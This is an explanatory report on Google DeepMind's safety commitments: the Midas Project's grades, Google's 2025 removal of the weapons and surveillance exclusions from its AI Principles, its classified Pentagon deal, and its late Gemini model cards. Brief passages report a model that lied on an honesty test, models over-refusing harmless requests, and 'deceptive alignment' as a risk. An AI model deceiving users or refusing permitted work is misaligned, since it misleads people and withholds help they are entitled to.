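# Google DeepMind's safety-policy changes as logged by the Midas Project's Watchtower

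## The Midas Project's trackers and its grade for Google

The Midas Project is a US watchdog nonprofit that monitors what AI companies promise about safety and whether they keep those promises. Two of its public records cover Google. Watchtower is an online dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of alleged violations. The Seoul Tracker is a report card on sixteen companies that made voluntary safety pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

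Google does most of its advanced AI work at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. The laboratory's main safety policy is the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of published rules for detecting and reducing severe risks from its most capable models, known in the industry as frontier models. The AI Principles, an older and broader statement from 2018, cover how Google will and will not use AI. Google rewrote them in February 2025. Google wrote both documents and decides for itself whether it has followed them. Other AI developers work in much the same way, and the Midas Project uses its trackers to try to check them from outside.

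### The organisation behind the trackers

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024 and is its executive director. It is a tax-exempt charity that relies on public donations, and according to its homepage, most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. The group does research, and when it finds that a company has backtracked, it tries to rally employees, customers and allied organisations until the company changes course.

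Johnston came to AI from animal advocacy. In the post launching the Midas Project's first major campaign, he argued that competition was pushing even cautious AI companies to cut corners, and that regulation, his preferred remedy, was arriving too slowly. Animal welfare groups had faced a similar problem with caged hens. They threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations, and most of the large US companies promised to switch to cage-free eggs. Johnston wanted to use the same method to change AI companies' safety policies. His first target was Cognition, a startup that had an autonomous coding agent called Devin and, as far as he could tell, no published safety policy. When a commenter asked why he had not started with the developers of the largest models, he replied that the group wanted to win and that Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign.

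The group later compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership. Johnston has discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast how OpenAI subpoenaed him.

The Midas Project has been open from the start about being a campaigning organisation, but it was less open about its people. One early reader complained that the website did not show who worked there or who paid for it. Johnston answered that public filings would disclose the funding, that contributors needed some privacy because the work could make powerful enemies, and that campaign groups often leave out staff pages. The reader was not quite persuaded, and the complaint has some force because the group demands disclosure from others. At the launch, Johnston was also a volunteer and board member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI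 later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledges, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Because of this connection, agreement between the two groups about Google is weaker corroboration than agreement between unconnected groups would be. None of this makes a particular finding wrong, and readers can check many of the findings against the companies' own documents.

### How Watchtower works

Watchtower logs cases in which a company changes a safety policy or, in the Midas Project's judgment, fails to follow one. The dashboard includes a written analysis of each case. The fullest account of how the group distinguishes between cases is *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher's spring 2026 article for the group's newsletter, *Model Republic*. She sorts recent cases by whether the company changed, ignored or evaded its rules.

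Her example of a changed rule comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. The change in the text is undisputed, but people disagree about whether it was justified.

She cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example of a company ignoring its own rule. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could not release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

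Evasion is harder to establish. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators found the wording unambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

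Some of these claims are much easier to prove than others. Anyone can show that a policy changed by comparing two versions of it. Proving that a company breached a numerical limit requires a test score and a release date, and the company may still dispute the limit's scope, as xAI did. An accusation of evasion depends on how one reads a sentence, and the company has usually offered its own reading.

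Gallagher classifies Google's case as evasion. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of the Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. She argues that performance improved enough to require a new risk evaluation under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, and later added that it had run further safety tests. This is the only Google case that her article links to the dashboard, and the date given is the product's release date. The strength of the charge depends on the framework's exact wording and on which model was running.

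When a company fully follows its own rules in releasing a model, there is no violation to log, so the number of entries against a company is a poor measure of how often it keeps its word.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the closest thing to a common standard for judging Google and its competitors. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government published its page for the commitments on 21 May 2024 and added further organisations to it on 7 February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four later signatories in its comparison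 of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The central promise is to set risk thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that states the point at which an unmitigated risk would become "intolerable" and explains how the company will stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below that point.

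A company might, for instance, set its threshold at the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability. If a model came close, the company would add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its files, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The company itself picks the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the safeguards suffice.

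The language on outside testing is much softer. The signatories agreed to take account of evaluations by independent testers and governments "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company could satisfy a literal reading of the second clause by announcing that it involves no outsiders. PauseAI quotes both clauses in its case against Google.

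Under the transparency clause, companies should report publicly on how they carry out the other commitments. Fortune (2025) quoted the clause's two exceptions in its April 2025 report on a missing safety document for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. Even then, they should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

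Much of this reporting happens through model cards, which are documents that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety testing. OpenAI calls its version a system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, has typical headings: suitable uses, known limitations, acceptable usage, and the approach to evaluating content safety. Under several of these, it refers the reader to the card for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Model cards matter to a watchdog because a framework only describes what a company intends to do, while the card is often the first public evidence of what it did for a given model. When a card is late, outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its framework.

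The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit in the series, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and no body to check compliance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came later. According to Gallagher, they require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. She objects that both laws still leave companies to write the rules and verify their own compliance.

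### The February 2025 grades

Johnston put the Seoul Tracker online as the Paris summit began. It gives each of the sixteen companies a letter grade based on what the Midas Project calls "five key components", which its homepage does not explain. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results in a press release on 19 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public.

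Ten companies fell short on at least one component, which leaves six that fell short on none, yet no company scored above a B-. Although this is not stated in the release, the grade must therefore reflect how good the Midas Project thought each policy was, as well as how many promises the company kept. A company could do everything it had literally promised and still get a mediocre grade.

Google's grade was no higher than B-. The press release gives no letter for Google and no breakdown by component, and it does not say whether Google was one of the ten. It credits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers that safety researchers had warned about: misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It also criticizes every company in the report for risk thresholds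 that were vague and did not cover enough.

Unlike some signatories, Google had a policy to assess. Google DeepMind first issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, well before the deadline, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a separate list of what companies have published, includes it. Any marks that Google lost must therefore have been for the contents of its policy or for its conduct.

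When Johnston released the tracker, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take". That warning is sensible. Each grade combines the quality of a company's written commitments with, where evidence existed, how well the company carried them out, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. In February 2025 the written commitments probably counted for more, since most of the frameworks were new and had governed few releases. The press release also does not explain how the components combine into a grade. Its factual claims, such as whether a company published a framework by the deadline, are more reliable than the difference between a B- and a C.

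Overall, he found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped, and the policies seemed to him to differ mainly in how vague they were. He singled out a disclaimer in Google's framework that made some of its protections depend on what other companies did. He also thought that even rough grades could show outsiders that some voluntary frameworks deserve more trust than others.

The grades also go out of date quickly, and Johnston planned to keep the tracker current. xAI, for example, had only a draft full of placeholders in February 2025 and replaced it with a fuller framework that August. Google has revised its framework more than once since then, so its 2025 grade applies to a version no longer in force.

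The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent outside assessment that covers Google. Like the Midas Project, the institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral. Both assessments criticize the companies' thresholds, which the Midas Project called vague in February 2025. In July 2026 the institute credited Google DeepMind and its main competitors with fuller frameworks but found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

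## Google's February 2025 rewrite of its AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract and, according to AP, published the principles within days.

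### The 2018 pledge

Google set out seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaks accepted norms, and technologies that violate international law and human rights.

Google never promised to stay out of military work. It said in the same text that it would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also expressed a "willingness to adapt" its approach as it learned, but it called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. In its 2023 progress report, Google still listed the exclusions and described the principles as an ethics charter for holding itself accountable.

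The exclusions seem to have had some effect. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner credits the principles with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. Turner was a research scientist at the lab until 2026 and is now one of the rewrite's sharpest critics.

### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google's rewritten *AI Principles* have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The document does not list any excluded applications.

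| What Google excluded in 2018 | What the text has offered since 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, Google proceeds only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | No exclusion, but Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Nothing |
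| Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific; a general line about promoting privacy and security |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | "Appropriate" human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align with those principles |

The rewrite weakened the exclusion for overall harm the least, because that exclusion had always let Google weigh benefits against risks, and this balancing test is now the general rule. The new text drops the weapons and surveillance exclusions entirely and contains neither word.

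In 2018 Google said it would not build technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It now promises oversight and due diligence instead, and mentions international law and human rights only as aims of those procedures, alongside "user goals" and social responsibility. When the user is a defence ministry, its goals may be what is in dispute. Google had also already promised "appropriate human direction and control" in 2018, which is arguably stronger than oversight, since a person can oversee a system without directing it.

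Most of the additions concern innovation and partnership: using AI to speed up scientific discovery, making breakthroughs broadly available, and working with governments on problems that no single group can solve. The rewrite also added a line on intellectual property. The oversight clause was still in the principles on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas captured a copy.

Google announced the rewrite without drawing attention to the deletions. It added a dated note to the top of the 2018 blog post, linking to the new version, and left the old text below. The same day, it published a longer post that was mostly about its annual responsibility report but also introduced version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. In that post, Google listed the three new headings but did not mention that it had removed the exclusions. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the missing passage for Bloomberg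 in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, using screenshots of the earlier page. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. Futurism credits Bloomberg with breaking the story.

### Google's explanation and the objections

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's reasons in that post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published common standards for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together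 on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They said Google would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would consider whether the customer needed custom research or only widely available technology.

The geopolitical argument supports doing more work with democratic armed forces. It is a weaker reason to drop the surveillance exclusion, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis and Manyika name respect for human rights among the values that should guide democracies, so one would expect them to keep that exclusion or explain why it had to be removed. They also do not claim that any of the new international standards restricts weapons work. The 2018 text already included the distinction between custom and general-purpose technology as one of four factors for evaluating likely uses.

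Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that Hassabis cannot both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing changed. The 2018 principles did include that test, but they also excluded weapons, with no exception for beneficial ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, has suggested that the company may have made the change because it feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, though he stressed that he had no inside information.

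Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that the deletion erased the work of many people at the company and that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Google could end up in the business of AI-based weapons. It objected to the language about democracies and national security, which appears in the blog post but not in the principles themselves. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained of vague wording that would permit sensitive military and surveillance uses.

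NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) makes the most specific criticism of the new wording, calling the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That goes slightly too far, since an internal review can still stop a project. In February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, found records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Still, Google had already entered the contest and advanced in it, and no outsider could have predicted the review's outcome from the 2025 text.

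### Did Google break its promise?

EPIC calls the rewrite a broken promise. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* describes it as "presumably reneging". In Gallagher's terms, it would count as changing a rule rather than ignoring one. To break the weapons exclusion, Google would have had to build or deploy a weapon while the exclusion was in force. The most criticized Pentagon contracts date from July 2025 and April 2026, after Google had withdrawn the exclusion. Google had also said from the start that it might adapt its approach, and it had not said how long the exclusions would last.

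Changing a rule in public before acting against it has some merit, because employees can leave, customers can object, and nobody has to rely on a promise the company has stopped keeping. Google deserves only partial credit, because it gave no advance notice and did not mention what it had deleted.

The critics' complaint still has force even if "broken" is the wrong word. Turner argues that principles are meant to bind people in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of them when the benefits look large. The 2018 exclusions mattered most to people who expected Google to be offered a lucrative or politically awkward military contract. Google removed the exclusions about five months before it signed such a contract. For those people, the practical result was much the same as a breach, although Google was more honest than a company that quietly ignores its own rule.

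### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In July 2025 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Gemini also powers GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. The platform grew from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

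The Pentagon then pressed its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google's staff could see that their company would face the same demand. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 of them urged Pichai to refuse classified military work, as AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

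The parties signed at 4 p.m. that same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract. The detailed terms come from The Information, whose report Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises:

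- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- Both sides agree that the system "should not" serve mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, unless people oversee and control it appropriately.
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

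Google told Reuters that it still believed AI should not serve those two purposes without appropriate human oversight. It also said that access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

Lawyers and academics doubted that the limits were binding. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). He thought OpenAI's contract at least seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it and other clauses might weaken that protection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

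Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and barred AI from profiling people not already under investigation. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, and by Turner's account they had not evaluated it when Google signed. Turner left over the agreement. His essay gives only his side, and he tells readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations because they cannot check them.

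The opposition has not changed Google's position so far. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the staff letter had reached about a thousand signatures. But a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had left workers with less leverage than in 2018. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two more employees, the research engineer Sofia Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient to deploy AI safely in classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, which have had no weapons exclusion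 since the 2025 rewrite.

### What the 2018 text would have barred

The 2018 principles would have allowed much of the Pentagon's use of Gemini. They did not exclude work just because it was classified, and they expressly allowed help with cybersecurity and training. A general-purpose assistant for military staff would probably have been acceptable.

The two standards differ most on weapons. The 2018 exclusion applied regardless of how closely people supervised the weapon. The 2026 contract discourages autonomous weapons only where appropriate human oversight is missing, so the Pentagon could comply with it fully and still use Gemini to help select targets under supervision. That use looks very much like directly facilitating injury. The 2018 exclusion covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its principal purpose, so it would probably have applied even if Google argued that Gemini's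 principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The 2018 text also committed Google to evaluating the likely uses of what it deployed, which is difficult on a network that it cannot see into.

The 2018 principles barred surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, while the contract permits whatever is lawful. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The old text could have ruled that out even though it is legal. The contract says only that it should not happen without appropriate oversight, and the clause covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States.

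The contract also bears on a separate promise that the rewrite did not change. In 2018 Google DeepMind and Hassabis each signed a pledge neither to take part in nor to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks supplying the Pentagon on these terms looks a lot like support. Failing to forbid a use is arguably different from supporting it, and there is no public evidence that Gemini runs any such weapon. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said current models are too large and too slow to embed in a drone, and was more worried about the precedent the contract sets for later models.

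## Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card and the Seoul commitments

Seven weeks after it rewrote the AI Principles, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A short card followed three weeks later, but it had no results from the tests for severe risks. Critics accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and an older pledge to the White House. The Midas Project had published its Seoul grades before the release, so Google's grade does not reflect the episode. Most of the pressure came from PauseAI, journalists and, eventually, British lawmakers.

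### From the release to the open letter

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had still not appeared, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) made the delay public.

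Google's head of product for Gemini had given TechCrunch a different reason on 3 April. She said there was no card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release, a remark quoted in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Her answer implied that Google did not have to publish a report yet, whereas the spokesperson's implied that it did and was working on one.

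Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, which it now called a "preview". According to PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April. By 9 May the card also had results from the severe-risk tests. A longer technical report came in late June. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people.

On 29 August Fortune reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they wanted Google to do three things:

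- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the exact dates of their testing.

Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

### What the first card contained

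Much of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was about performance. It compared the model's scores in mathematics, coding and other subjects with those of its competitors. The safety figures came from automated tests of ordinary harmful content and showed modest improvements over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy".

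On severe risks, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the types of test it used but gave no results. It promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" and did not mention any testers from outside the company.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a version adapted for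 coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

The next version of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, shows some of what the public had been missing. It reports that the model reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. But the model did set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its mitigations. In biology and related fields, the model gave accurate technical detail that could lower some barriers for attackers with few resources, though it could not reliably get them past the hardest stages.

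These results are fairly reassuring, but the model card of 16 April did not mention the cyber warning, which is the kind of information people read safety reports for.

### Did Google assess the risks before deployment?

Commitment I of the Seoul text requires companies to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models" before deploying them, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of this clause by publishing its report late and omitting outside testing from it. Both complaints are about disclosure, but a company can assess a model properly without telling anyone. Showing a breach of commitment I would require evidence that Google released the model without an adequate assessment.

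Google's defence is that it tested the model before releasing it. Its spokesperson listed internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which people outside the model's development team carry out to inform release decisions. According to the April card, Google carried out its evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, before the release.

Google gave the best reply to this in its May update, where it wrote that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will stay under the level. Its rules therefore allowed it to release a new model based on the previous model's results.

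Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks at some point, but the May card does not make clear whether it did so before 25 March. Google also removed the phrase "prior to release" from the April card's description of testing, though that may be ordinary editing. Bankston's first explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

The commitment is to assess the model that the company is about to deploy, and extrapolating from an older model is a weak way to do that when the company is advertising the new one as a large improvement. The cyber alert also suggests that the margin below the levels was shrinking. If Google did rely on Gemini 2.0's results, it could still argue that this was an assessment and that its prediction proved correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of the levels.

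The part of commitment I about outside evaluations is hard to break because "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the company. The public evidence does not establish a breach of the commitment as a whole.

### Did Google report what it found?

The complaint about lateness fits better under the Seoul transparency clause. The clause makes exceptions for risky and commercially sensitive information, but neither explains the delay very well, since Google published the severe-risk results about six weeks after releasing the model.

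However, the clause sets no deadline, and Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". It said a detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. That is a decent defence if the clause is read literally, but this reading makes the promise much less useful, because people need safety information most when they start using a model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane sold on the understanding that its maker would look into safety later.

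Google's other defence, that the March release was only experimental, is weaker. The company ran the benchmarks in its April model card on the March model, and in May it revised the card to call that model the experimental version of 25 March instead of "Preview". The March and April releases were the same model under different labels, and anyone could use it from the first day. If a company could delay its obligations by calling a public product experimental, the obligations would mean very little, which is presumably why the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment by public access.

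Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. Along with other leading AI companies, it agreed to publish a report for every major public release that was more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn quote the required contents, and the first card matches them poorly:

| What the 2023 pledge asked for | What Google published on 16 April 2025 |
|---|---|
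| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities where responsible to disclose | Automated content-safety results; nothing on dangerous capabilities |
| Significant limitations in performance | A short, general list |
| Effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias | No discussion |
| Results of adversarial testing | A statement that red teaming took place, without detailed results |

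Google later disclosed its dangerous-capability results, which undercuts any argument that disclosing them would be irresponsible. It could still say that the pledge was voluntary and had no deadline. Whether an "experimental" model counts as a major public release is also debatable, though Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered, and Google's own advertising supports them. This seems to me the clearest of the charges against Google, because it published no report for three weeks and then published one that fell short of what it had promised.

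The G7 code of conduct, which Google joined in October 2023, is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Companies that follow it report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the April model card covered most of these topics once Google published it.

### Did Google explain who tested the model?

Commitment VIII commits companies to explaining "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. Even on a literal reading, a company that says nothing does not comply.

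At first, Google's spokesperson did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart had evaluated the model, although Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. The April model card did not mention external testing. Google then began to mention "third party external testers" without naming them. In the technical reports Google had released by June, PauseAI found no testers' names and no statement about whether governments had taken part.

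The May card made this gap more important. Google said in it that it did not run its own open-ended expert assessments of chemical risks, and that its outside testers covered chemistry. But it reported only its internal results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the card left out what the outside testers found.

Google confirmed the British institute's involvement on 29 August, in its reply to the lawmakers' letter. The spokesperson told Nolan that the institute and other third parties test Google's models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement did not say when the institute had access, so it does not show that the testing preceded the public release. Other companies have been more exact. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the British institute an early version of a model on 22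 September 2025, and lists what the institute examined.

PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could answer that the clause mentions governments only as an example and sets no deadline, and that by the end of April it had disclosed its use of outside testers. That answer is weaker for the first five weeks than for the later months, because in those weeks Google had explained nothing and was declining to answer direct questions. This was probably a breach, which Google repaired slowly and only in part. It did not confirm the government's role until five months after the release, in a statement to a reporter.

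### How Google compared with its competitors

Other AI companies' safety reporting had similar problems in the spring of 2025. Kahn and Nolan judged Meta's Llama 4 card about as short and thin as Google's. OpenAI had published its Deep Research system card weeks late, and it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

Some people think Google's breach was partial and that Meta and xAI did worse. The record supports this for xAI, which had only a draft framework when the Seoul deadline passed and in August 2025 released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Google and Meta are closer, at least on model cards. Anthropic set a much higher standard. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Anthropic's card for two Claude models at 122 pages, including 36 on frontier risks, while Fortune counted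 six pages in Google's first card.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's timing has improved since then, at least for its main models.

| Model | Public release | First model card | Fuller safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | In the card by 9 May 2025; technical report in late June |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Separate report, November 2025 |
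| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Same day | Separate report, October 2026 |

The card dates for the two newer models come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The improvement followed the lawmakers' letter, but there is no public evidence that the letter caused it.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included a table of severe-risk results from the start and linked to the longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). There, Google explained how it thinks each kind of harm could occur and how the model scored. For cybersecurity, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each step would have cost the attackers, and estimated how far AI could lower those costs. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set and none of 13 in a newer one, which was enough to trigger the alert but not to reach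 the Critical Capability Level.

Google also described findings from outside testers. Those who examined chemical and biological risks concluded that the model could save trained users time but gave untrained users little help. Google said the outside findings had informed its decision about the thresholds, which is in line with commitment I. But the outside testers had used an earlier version of the model, and Google relied on its own checks to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

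The blog thezvi credited Google with publishing the card and safety results at release this time, but expressed disappointment that Google still did not name its outside testers. A named tester can confirm or dispute the company's account. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. This met part of the lawmakers' third demand, but it came about three weeks after the release and did not include testing dates.

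Gemini 4 Argon raises the question of timing again, because Google announced it on 30 September 2026, 13 days before the public release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model then as "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave access to a select group of trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds unspecified "partners" and reports that Google was withholding wider access until it had done more safety and performance testing. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, with paying subscribers getting it in the Gemini app.

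Google published on time by the lawmakers' definition of deployment. Vetted users outside the company had been using the model, with fewer guardrails than usual, for almost two weeks before Google published its safety report. A stricter critic could object to this, but a small trial is a sensible way to find problems before a wide launch, and it is very different from giving an undocumented model to everyone.

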